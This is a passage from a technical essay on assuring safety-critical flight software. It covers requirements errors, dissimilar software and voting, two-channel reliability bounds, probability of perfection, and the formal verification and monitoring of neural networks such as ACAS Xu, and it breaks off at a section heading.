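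The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a small-kernel prover, for the proofs down to C code. For the step from C to binary, it also used automatic tools that it says offer less assurance. The team advises anyone worried about the proof to worry first about the listed assumptions. All the major provers had contained flaws, but Rushby knew of no false theorem from one of them that anyone had relied on.

Rushby also put numbers on the doubt that remains after careful work. An assessor might assign a probability of about 10^-4 to a mistake in the formal statements, a similar figure to gaps in the analysis, and 10^-5 or less to an unsound tool. Together these come to

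10^-4 + 10^-4 + 10^-5 = 2.1 × 10^-4

which is about twice the 10^-4 that Rushby allotted to the whole proof in the same example. The difference hardly matters, because the figures are suggested degrees of belief and nobody has measured them. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer who starts out ignorant, it would take almost 10,000 earlier specifications, all correct, to justify a 10^-4 chance that the next one is wrong. No such record exists, and the history of the Z specifications is discouraging. Rushby left open whether anyone could credibly claim 10^-6.

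The sum also leaves out errors in the requirements. This omission may be minor for a small backup program with a few simple requirements, but it matters for a function like MCAS, where wrong requirements caused the accidents.

### Do most serious problems start in requirements?

Rushby's claim that requirements cause essentially all flight-software failures rests on limited evidence. The 2011 paper gives no counts, and in 2009 Rushby supported a similar statement with five official documents on recent accidents and incidents. Two of them concern aircraft that pitched unexpectedly off Western Australia, an Airbus A330 in 2008 and a Boeing 777 a few years earlier.

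The A330 fits the claim well. One of its three air-data units sent false spikes in the angle of attack, and the flight-control computers' spike filter was not designed to handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The 777 is harder to classify. Its software let a unit use an accelerometer already identified as faulty, which is a coding error if a requirement forbade it and a requirements error otherwise.

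Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, not aircraft. It attributed 44 percent primarily to the specification, 15 percent to design and implementation, and 21 percent to changes made after the system entered service. Specification was the largest category, but it accounted for far less than "essentially all" of the incidents.

Aviation could still have a higher share of requirements faults, because DO-178C requires so much checking of code against requirements. Few coding mistakes survive that checking, but code that correctly implements a wrong requirement can pass all of it. Incident reports also leave out faults caught in time, such as the 787's overflowing counter, which looks like a design or coding mistake.

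The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that when certified flight software has contributed to an accident, the cause has usually been its requirements. It does not show that most dangerous faults begin in the requirements, since manufacturers do not publish records of the faults they find themselves. The A320 recall could support either side, because Airbus has not published what changed in L104.

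If requirements are the main remaining problem, proving code against them mostly makes an already reliable step cheaper and more thorough. Rushby sees the weak point as the handover from the engineers who write an aircraft system's requirements to those who turn them into software requirements, and he recommends applying formal analysis there. Rockwell Collins reported that model checking was useful for testing whether software requirements satisfied safety properties. The system requirements that precede them are usually too abstract for conventional model checkers, which need concrete values, but newer ones can work with partly specified functions and quantities.

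## How redundancy, monitors and proofs combine into a system failure rate

Testing can show that a flight-control program fails less than about once in 100,000 hours. A proof can show that the program has a specific property, but it gives no failure rate. Neither method can establish a failure rate as low as 10^-9 per hour. Engineers reach that figure for hardware by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate channels, which raises the question of whether they can do the same for software.

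### Three programs and a vote

Copies of one program share its faults, so some developers have separate teams each write a program for the same function, an approach known as dissimilar software or N-version programming. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce.

Butler and Finelli work through an example with three programs, each of which runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. The vote goes wrong when at least two programs fail on the same run. If the failures are independent, each of the three possible pairs fails with probability 10^-6 × 10^-6, and over the 3,600 runs in an hour the total is

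3 × 10^-12 × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^-8

If we don't assume that the programs fail independently, the system failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 10^-2. It is 0 if no two programs ever fail on the same run. If all three always fail together, voting doesn't help and the rate is 3.6 × 10^-3. The upper limit is rough because it counts every failure of any program as a system failure.

Tests cannot settle where in this range a real system lies. Suppose that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the programs fail independently, they would calculate a failure probability of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

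Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those from a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

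Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures. The actual count was 100 standard deviations from that prediction, far more than Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

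Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs written in different places also failed on the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them too.

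Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications and did not mean dissimilar software was useless. Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

### Why separate programs fail together

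Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each of two programs has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. Multiplying would give a joint failure probability of 10^-6, but the true figure is

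0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4

which is a hundred times higher. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, and the second program's chance of failing on it is 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula for the probability that both programs fail, which is the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance. The covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for one program are also hard for the other. In the example, it accounts for almost all of the 10^-4. An assessor therefore cannot work out the reliability of the pair from the reliability of each program alone, and measuring a covariance small enough to be useful would take as much testing as measuring the whole system.

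Dissimilar software can still be worth having. Daniels and Tudor quote a 1997 analysis by the software researcher Les Hatton, who used only Knight and Leveson's data and found that a vote among three programs improved reliability 5 to 9 times on average over a typical single program. Knight and Leveson's published counts suggest a larger gain if the vote fails whenever two of the three programs do. Averaged over all 2,925 ways of choosing three programs, the vote would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, while an average single program fails on about 700, or 19 times as many. If the programs failed independently, the gain would have been several hundredfold.

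These gains are all averages, but an assessor has to judge one particular set of programs. A voting system that included the Virginia program and its partner from Irvine would have failed at least as often as the Virginia program alone. Even if a factor of 5 to 9 applied to flight software, it would reduce a tested failure rate of 10^-5 per hour to about 10^-6, still a thousand times the limit for catastrophic conditions.

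The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be that three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. Using language models removes much of the cost, but the versions can still share mistakes, and these may be more common if one model writes every version.

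### Dissimilar computers at Airbus

Airbus uses dissimilar software as extra protection on top of level A development. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that each flight-control computer has a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks the command channel. The channels run different software on hardware of basically the same design. If their results diverge significantly, the computer disconnects its outputs and a standby computer takes over.

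Airbus aircraft also carry two types of flight-control computer. On the A320, these are the ELACs involved in the 2025 recall and the spoiler and elevator computers, or SECs. The A380's primary and secondary computers have different processors, code generators and functional specifications. The secondary computers are simpler and leave out functions such as the protections that keep the aircraft within safe limits. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so a mistake in it would have affected every program. Airbus's arrangement gives some protection against that kind of mistake too, at least in the functions the simpler computers leave out.

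In 2006, Traverse and colleagues described two flights on which the second type of computer had helped. On an A320, both ELACs stopped when the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose, because a batch of them contained a component that could not withstand the heat it was meant to. On an A340, a peculiar hardware failure in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. These cases show that dissimilar computers protect against shared causes that nobody foresaw, but both causes were in hardware, so the cases are not evidence about software faults.

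When Littlewood and Rushby were writing, Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and they knew of no critical failure where Airbus had used dissimilar software. If there was none, the 3.0 / T rule gives an upper bound of 7.5 × 10^-8 failures per hour at 95 percent confidence, which is 75 times the limit for catastrophic conditions. Even this bound depends on treating several aircraft types and many software versions as a single product.

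Airbus also learned that two teams working separately do not reliably choose dissimilar electronic components. So few companies make these components that the teams are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. The teams now agree in advance to use different parts.

Traverse and colleagues wrote that no clear rule required tolerance of design faults unless the applicant wanted to do less development assurance work. EASA later took a stricter position and refused to rely on development assurance alone for flight controls, but according to Daniels and Tudor, the agency insists that it requires independence, not dissimilar software as such. The FAA disagreed with EASA, and in 2022 the two agencies were still trying to agree on a common position.

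Daniels and Tudor object that the paper behind EASA's position cites three studies of dissimilar software that do not support that position. According to the studies, the benefit depends on how often the programs fail together, which nobody can measure well. This is a good argument against assigning dissimilar software a failure probability in the fault tree, but a weaker one against requiring a second, different system for flying the aircraft, since that system helps whenever it survives a failure that disables the first.

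### The probability of perfection

Littlewood proposed avoiding the covariance by asking how likely it is that a program is "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, which Rushby explains is relative to the requirements as written, while perfection is relative to what the requirements should have been. The software behind the 737 MAX crashes largely met its written requirements but was not perfect.

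A perfect program cannot fail, so a failure requires the program to be imperfect and also to fail on the occasion in question:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

According to Rushby, the nuclear and aviation industries each estimate only one of the two factors in this formula. Nuclear assessors assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and test until they can show that the second is below a limit, typically 10^-3 per demand. If they accepted even a 90 percent chance of perfection, they would have to show only 10^-2, and the number of failure-free demands needed for 99 percent confidence would fall from about 4,600 to 460. Aviation in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so it sets the second factor to 1 and relies entirely on the development process.

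The formula may also answer Rushby's puzzle about why more checking should mean fewer failures, since each extra check can raise the probability that the program is perfect. Rushby used the formula to estimate the probability that a level A program is imperfect. The incident record suggested a failure rate of about 10^-7 per hour, and heavy testing of whole aircraft might have brought the failure rate of an imperfect program down to 10^-3 per hour. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a probability of about 10^-4. Both inputs are guesses, and Rushby offered the result only as plausible.

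A finished program either has a dangerous fault or does not, so the probability that it is perfect needs interpreting. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, Zhao (2016) says it can mean either the share of perfect programs among all those that a similar process might have produced for the same task, or an assessor's degree of belief that the particular program is perfect. An assessor would like to base the belief on the share, but nobody has measured it.

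### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby's main result covers a system with two channels, either of which can put the system into a safe state. One channel is complex and certain to have faults, so assessors claim only that it rarely fails. The other is so simple that it may be perfect. This design is based on the Sizewell B reactor's protection system and its hard-wired backup.

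The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so knowing it gives no clue to whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and the simple channel has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the result is

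10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7 per demand

The failure probabilities of two ordinary programs can't be multiplied, because one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, which makes the other more likely to fail as well. Littlewood and Rushby's result still holds for hard inputs because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex channel does.

Flight control runs continuously instead of waiting for demands. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood prove the corresponding result for hourly failure rates. The system's failure rate is at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the simple channel's probability of imperfection. They apply this result only to missed deadlines, where testers can easily tell success from failure. They argue that a simple channel with a proven schedule has less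 than one chance in 1,000 of ever missing a deadline, and that the whole system could miss a deadline less than once in ten million hours.

Burns and Littlewood also describe a flawed proof. In 1994, researchers supposedly proved an analysis of message delays on the CAN bus, a data connection used in cars, and manufacturers relied on it for at least 20 million vehicles before someone found a flaw in 2007. Burns and Littlewood reason that the flaw would not have caused any message to miss its deadline. Still, the case illustrates that a probability of imperfection of 10^-3 is a demanding claim, even for a small and well-studied problem.

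The result of the multiplication is also an average over two very different possibilities. The system never fails if the simple channel is perfect, but if that channel is imperfect, the system may fail on one demand in 10,000, a thousand times as often as the calculated figure. Every aircraft of a type carries the same design, so either all of them have a sound backup or none do. The FAA's rules on hidden hardware failures deal with a similar problem, but those failures affect only some aircraft, and a mechanic can find them.

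### Monitors and false alarms

On an aircraft, the simple channel is usually a monitor, which checks that the complex channel's commands stay within safety limits and disconnects that channel if they do not. Rushby notes that ARP 4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, lets a level A function consist of a level C operating channel and a level A monitor. He considers his result with Littlewood a rigorous basis for this rule.

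A monitor turns a wrong command into a loss of function, which is an improvement only if something else can take over. It can also disconnect a healthy channel. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms at 1 in 1,000, and tests show that such a fault would cause one less than once in 10,000 hours. The expected rate of false disconnections is then less than 10^-7 per hour. Making the main channel more reliable does not reduce this rate, because false alarms can occur when the main channel is working correctly.

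At a nuclear plant, a false alarm shuts down the reactor, which is expensive but safe. An airliner in flight has no such safe state. If a standby computer takes over after a false alarm, the passengers may not notice. But a standby with the same monitoring software and sensor data may disconnect itself a moment later, as happened with Ariane 5's two inertial units. A monitored system therefore still needs some dissimilar software, or a simple backup that does not depend on the monitor.

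The monitor also has to check the right limits, using reliable data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even when everything after it is dissimilar. For example, the spike filter at fault in the 2008 A330 upset had no dissimilar backup program.

### Doubts that both channels share

The multiplication is valid if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice assessors only have beliefs about them, and a single doubt can affect both. For example, suppose that there is one chance in 100 that the engineers misunderstood the hazard. If they did, the complex channel fails on 1 percent of demands and the simple one has a 10 percent chance of being imperfect. If they did not, neither ever fails. On average the complex channel then fails with probability 10^-4, and the simple one is imperfect with probability 10^-3, as before. But the system fails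 with a probability of up to

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-5

which is a hundred times the product of the two averages.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a separate probability, C, for everything that could defeat both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement or a shared sensor. The bound becomes approximately

C + P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

They think 10^-7 might be defensible for C but suggest 10^-5 as a cautious value. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 10^-4 or 10^-5, and the recommended limit for common causes in British civil nuclear systems is 10^-5. If C is 10^-5, the total is 10^-5 + 10^-7, so the carefully argued product adds only 1 percent to C.

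The main obstacle to using the method for airliners is the term for failures the two channels share. A main channel tested to 10^-5 per hour and a monitor with a 10^-4 chance of imperfection would give a product of 10^-9 per hour, but the shared term would also have to be well below 10^-9. That term includes the possibility of a wrong requirement, the best-documented way in which certified software has contributed to accidents. The method can show that the software in the two channels is not the weakest point, which directs attention to whatever the channels share.

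### Failure-free hours with a prior belief

Failure-free hours also justify more confidence in a program if the observer already thought it was probably perfect. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about the program's reliability and sees it run for T hours without failing can give it only an even chance of surviving another T hours. An observer with the prior belief in perfection can give it a much higher chance.

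Bayesian calculations usually require an assessor to say how likely each possible failure rate is, which hardly anyone can do honestly. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask for only one or two statements about the failure rate, then assume the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with them. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference.

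An expert who is 99 percent confident that a program's failure probability is below 10^-5 still has to assume a probability of about 10^-2, because in the worst case the remaining 1 percent of belief is on a program that always fails. Bishop and colleagues had heard safety experts argue that this level of confidence made it safe to assume 10^-3. To claim 10^-3 without any tests, an expert would have to be 99.91 percent confident that the true figure was below 10^-4. A few tests can lower the figure sharply. An expert who is 99 percent confident of a failure probability below 5 × 10^-4 must assume about 0.0105 before testing, but only 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure.

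Now suppose that the assessor is 90 percent sure that a program is perfect and says nothing about how often it fails if it is not. Let m be the average chance, over the assessor's beliefs, that an imperfect program survives T hours. The program survives T hours with probability 0.9 + 0.1m. An imperfect program that survives T hours with probability q survives 2T hours with probability q², and the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. The program therefore survives 2T hours with probability at least 0.9 + 0.1m². After T clean hours, its chance of surviving another T is at least

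(0.9 + 0.1m²) / (0.9 + 0.1m)

This ratio is 1 if m is 0, because every imperfect program would already have failed, and 1 if m is 1, because imperfect programs would practically never fail. It is lowest at m = 0.487, where it is 0.974. For example, if 900 of 1,000 programs are perfect and the other 100 each have a 48.7 percent chance of surviving T hours, on average 948.7 survive the first T hours and 923.7 also survive the next T hours, and 923.7 / 948.7 = 0.974. The assessor can therefore be at least 97 percent sure of another T hours without failure, whatever T is.

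If the belief in perfection is π instead of 0.9, the same steps give a minimum of 2√π / (1 + √π). A similar calculation gives the worst possible chance of a failure in the next hour, and so the number of clean hours needed to bring it down to 10^-9:

| Belief in perfection before testing | Chance of surviving another T hours, at least | Clean hours for 10^-9 in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 280 million |
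| 90% | 97.4% | 39 million |
| 99% | 99.7% | 3.7 million |
| 99.99% | 99.998% | 37,000 |

An assessor who accepted Rushby's figure of 10^-4 for the probability that level A software is imperfect could support a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour with 37,000 hours of failure-free testing, which a hundred rigs could run in about two weeks. The worst case is an imperfect program that fails about once in 37,000 hours, because a much worse one would probably have failed during the test and a much better one would rarely fail afterwards. Such a program has a 37 percent chance of passing, so the chance of a failure in the next hour is 10^-4 × 0.37 / 37,000 = 10^-9.

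But almost all of this comes from the belief. After the test, there would still be about a one in 27,000 chance that the program contained a fault that caused a failure every 37,000 hours. In a fleet that flies six million hours a year, such a fault would cause some 160 failures annually. An airline passenger might accept the average failure rate, but a regulator has to consider that the fault could affect the whole fleet.

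The 97 percent also applies only to the next T hours. If the assessor began 90 percent sure, the guaranteed chance of surviving another 10T hours is about 93 percent, and for 100T hours it is 90.5 percent, barely above the original belief. A test of a few hundred thousand hours therefore adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence about the 10^8 hours that a successful type may fly. It is more useful for deciding whether to allow the first few months of service, after which the assessor can use the fleet's record to justify the next period.

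Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Zhao derives conservative claims of perfection from failure-free tests, the record of earlier products of the same process, and formal proofs, but notes that some of the results are very pessimistic. An assessor can reduce the pessimism by ruling out beliefs that no reasonable person would hold. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", which allows the simple channel to have faults as long as it almost never fails. This claim is easier to defend, but the assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still depend on each other. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* extends the worst-case approach to two dissimilar programs and shows how to update the bound after the pair has handled a number of demands without failing.

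### Where the 90 percent comes from

All of these results depend on a number that somebody has to supply. Bishop and colleagues argue that belief in perfection is easier to express than belief in a tiny failure rate. If a program has a simple function, a simple design and a formal proof, engineers can judge that its developers may have got it completely right. Few people can sensibly judge whether a complicated program fails 10^-7 or 10^-8 times an hour, and experts are known to be poor at estimating such extremes.

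A track record is one possible basis for believing that a program is perfect. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer who starts out ignorant, eight perfect programs from the same process would justify a 90 percent probability that the next one is perfect. A 99 percent probability would require 98 perfect programs. But it is hard to know that the earlier programs were perfect. The 787's generator software would have counted as perfect until Boeing found the overflowing counter, and the A320's new elevator software would have too, until the flight from Cancun. If one program out of ten turns out to have a dangerous fault, the rule gives an 83 percent probability that the next is perfect.

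A proof is a better source, but only for some programs. For a monitor that checks a few limits taken directly from the aircraft's safety analysis, an assessor can read the whole specification, and 90 percent may even be conservative. For a complete flight-control program, 90 percent would be hard to defend, because much of the doubt concerns requirements that a proof assumes are correct. The belief also applies to only one version of the program. Littlewood and Rushby add that a single failure in testing, or fault found by analysis, disproves the claim of perfection, and that the developers must then replace the whole channel.

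Regulators have been reluctant to put numbers on their confidence in reliability claims. They licensed Sizewell B on evidence about how its software was developed and on an analysis of the code. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody recorded how confident the regulators were, or needed to be, in the figure of one failure in 1,000 demands. During later work for a British advisory committee, some members suggested that the industry should have to show that its claims were "as confident as reasonably practicable", but by 2011 no regulator had adopted the idea. IEC 61508 does not say how confident an assessor must be that a system has reached its safety integrity level.

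None of these papers reports a case in which a regulator accepted a numerical probability of perfection. Aviation safety assessments have no place for such a number, because they contain no failure rate for software and DO-178C does not supply one. The industry's guidelines accept a level C channel with a level A monitor on engineering judgment, and a manufacturer using this design does not have to multiply any probabilities.

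## Flight functions learned from data

The programs discussed so far all start from written requirements, but some functions are hard to specify that way. Nobody can list the combinations of pixels that show a runway, so engineers collect many photographs, mark the runway in each, and run a training procedure that produces a program from these examples. The program is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the network's outputs agree with the examples.

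A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. The most common type, called a ReLU, passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

### Requirements and coverage

Under DO-178C, reviewers check source code against detailed requirements. The code that runs a neural network can pass this check easily because it is a short loop that multiplies and adds. An engineer could also prove it correct. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, and no requirement explains why a weight is 0.37 rather than 0.41. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, list this loss of traceability among the main obstacles to certification.

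They also point out that structural coverage stops being useful for neural networks, because every input passes through every neuron and a single test can reach 100 percent. If a ReLU is written as a branch, covering it takes one positive and one negative weighted sum, but a handful of tests would usually provide both. Coverage also cannot expose missing requirements or unintended code in a network, since no neuron has a stated purpose.

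Formal proof has a similar problem. An engineer would like to prove that the network's output is right whenever the image shows a runway. Writing that as a formula requires a mathematical definition of the images that show a runway, and engineers used a network because they did not have one.

### A hundred thousand images

Networks run quickly enough to be tested on many images, but even a large test without errors can't rule out frequent errors in flight. If a network gets all of 100,000 independent test images right, its error rate is below 3 × 10^-5 per image at 95 percent confidence, by the 3.0 / T rule. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so this bound still allows about one error an hour.

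If a single wrong image could cause a catastrophe, the FAA's limit would require an error rate of no more than

10^-9 / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^-14 per image

Showing that would take about 10^14 images without an error, a billion times as many as the testers had.

A sensible design would not act on a single image. If it took three wrong images in a row to mislead the aircraft, and errors were independent, the probability for any three successive images would be at most

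(3 × 10^-5)^3 = 2.7 × 10^-14

which is just within the limit. This calculation makes the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of similar programs. At landing speed, an aircraft moves about seven meters between images. The next one shows the same runway under the same sun, through the same rain on the lens, and a network that misreads one image will probably misread the next. If there is an even chance that an error lasts for three images, the probability is about 1.5 × 10^-5, more than 500 million times the calculated figure.

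The test images have the same problem if they come from video. At 600 images per landing, 100,000 images come from only about 167 landings. If the conditions that cause errors last for a whole landing, the testers have only 167 independent trials and can claim only that the network fails on fewer than 1.8 percent of landings. Suppose low sun makes the network fail on one landing in a hundred. There is a 19 percent chance that none of the 167 landings has low sun. The network would then make no errors in the test although it is wrong on 1 percent of images, over 300 times the bound the testers calculated from the 100,000 images.

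Images from more airports, seasons and kinds of weather help, but testers still have to match the mix of conditions in real flying. According to EASA, as quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the main challenge was guaranteeing that what a network learns from sampled data carries over to data it has not seen.

Fixing errors is also harder than in ordinary software. When a network fails a test, developers typically add similar images to the training data and train it again, which can change weights throughout the network. The earlier failure-free results are then weak evidence about the new version. If the developers used the test images to guide the retraining, those images are no longer an independent sample.

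### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tried formal proof most thoroughly on a collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, which the FAA developed for unmanned aircraft. It repeatedly gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up each advisory in a table. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, but a set of 45 neural networks that approximates it needs about 3 megabytes.

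Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height, which the designers divided into nine steps. Each has five inputs, describing the positions, directions and speeds of the aircraft, and 300 neurons in six layers. It scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Properties are much easier to state for these networks than for one that processes camera images, because these networks take only five input numbers, each with a physical meaning. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes the ten standard properties for these networks as requirements that all inputs in a given region produce outputs in a safe region. Under one of them, the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

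A tool can prove such a property by splitting the inputs into cases. For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with their sum as the output. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval analysis finds that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum could be as high as 2, and this doesn't prove the property. But if the tool treats negative and positive x separately, one neuron always outputs 0 in each case, so the sum is at most 1 and the property holds.

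Once a tool has fixed which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is linear and checking a property is a routine calculation, but 300 neurons can produce up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extended the standard algorithm for linear problems to ReLUs and split cases only where necessary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

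### What verifiers can decide now

The yearly competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 results cover 13 tools. The ACAS Xu benchmark checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three tools decided every case, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

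Formal verification can now handle some networks with more than 100 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 benchmark properties for an image classifier with 138 million. Each property states that no small change to a chosen set of pixels in one photograph changes the classifier's answer. A proof therefore covers an enormous number of images, but all of them are nearly identical to that photograph. It does not cover a photograph taken the next morning, so an engineer who wants to make a claim about real flights still has to rely on sampling.

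Training a network to be provable also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small color photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent would still be classified correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. On a benchmark that includes deliberately difficult cases from such networks, the best tool decided 38 of 60 cases.

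A benchmark based on a taxiing controller gets around the image problem by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images from four numbers. These are the aircraft's distance from the taxiway center line, its heading error and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools decided all 60 cases, each a check of whether the controller's output stays close to that of a simpler model. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce. They do not show whether real cameras produce other images, which is probably the more important question.

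The tools are also less mature than those Airbus uses on conventional code. One competitor, SobolBox, relies on sampling, and its developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound", so they would not count as proof under DO-333. The judges penalized NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times for wrong answers or for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such penalties, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A clean competition record still reflects only a sample of cases. The organizers eventually want to require tools to output checkable proofs.

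Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a flight computer rounds. In borderline cases, the answer can depend on how the computer does the calculation, and the organizers had to write special rules for these cases. The limiter that moved a surface the wrong way after a 16-bit number wrapped around had a cruder version of the same problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers train networks on powerful computers with software that may be unsuitable for aircraft, and that moving a trained network to a flight computer can introduce small differences.

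### From a proved property to collision avoidance

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The network could still alternate between advising weak left and weak right turns, satisfying the property every time while the aircraft continued almost straight ahead into the intruder.

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response. A proof of safety therefore has to cover the motion of the aircraft as well as the network. In one approach, a verifier calculates which advisories the network could issue from a set of positions, a model of flight calculates where the aircraft could then be, and the two steps repeat.

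*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports a successful proof of this kind for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. They found that a system using an early prototype of the actual ACAS Xu networks was unsafe, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly and maneuvers ideally, and an intruder that flies straight.

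This result is strong evidence against the prototype, because realistic sensors and a turning intruder would presumably make matters worse. It isn't evidence against later versions or networks in general. A successful proof would have been weaker evidence, because it would have applied only with idealized sensors and an intruder that doesn't turn. The network verifier's 139 proved cases are correct, but they cover a narrower property than whether the aircraft will collide.

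### A conventional monitor around the network

The usual approach is to have the network do the difficult computation and a conventionally developed program check its output. The limiter from the earlier section could do part of this checking. Its proof does not depend on the source of the command, so the surface would stay in range and move smoothly even if a network supplied the commands. But if the network commanded full deflection in the wrong direction, the repaired limiter would let the surface get there from the center within four seconds.

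A useful monitor therefore has to check whether a command is right, which requires its own source of information. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) work through a hypothetical level A example in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the center line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer.

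A monitor could compare the network's estimate with the radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway. If the beam is accurate enough to catch every dangerous error, the autopilot could probably steer by it without the network. If the beam is less accurate, the monitor has to allow some disagreement. On a runway 45 meters wide, a tolerance of 15 meters would let the network steer the aircraft two-thirds of the way from the center line to the edge.

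The monitor could also check that successive estimates are physically possible, since an aircraft cannot jump ten meters sideways in a tenth of a second. This would catch erratic errors but not a steady error, such as mistaking a painted line at the edge of the runway for the center line. Comparing the three cameras would not necessarily catch a steady error either, because low sun or standing water may cause errors in all of them.

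A program that recognizes unfamiliar images would help, but if it is also a neural network, engineers need evidence for it too. If a false alarm disconnected the steering network while the aircraft was rolling down a runway at high speed, a pilot or another system would have to steer. Paul and colleagues consider one version in which a pilot can override the system and another with no human, which would need an independent backup.

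Monitors work better when a simple physical test can check a function's output. A conventional program could predict where both aircraft would be if the pilot or autopilot followed an ACAS Xu advisory, and reject a turn toward the intruder. But this check depends on the same sensors as the network, and on an assumption about what the intruder will do next.

### The rules in late 2026

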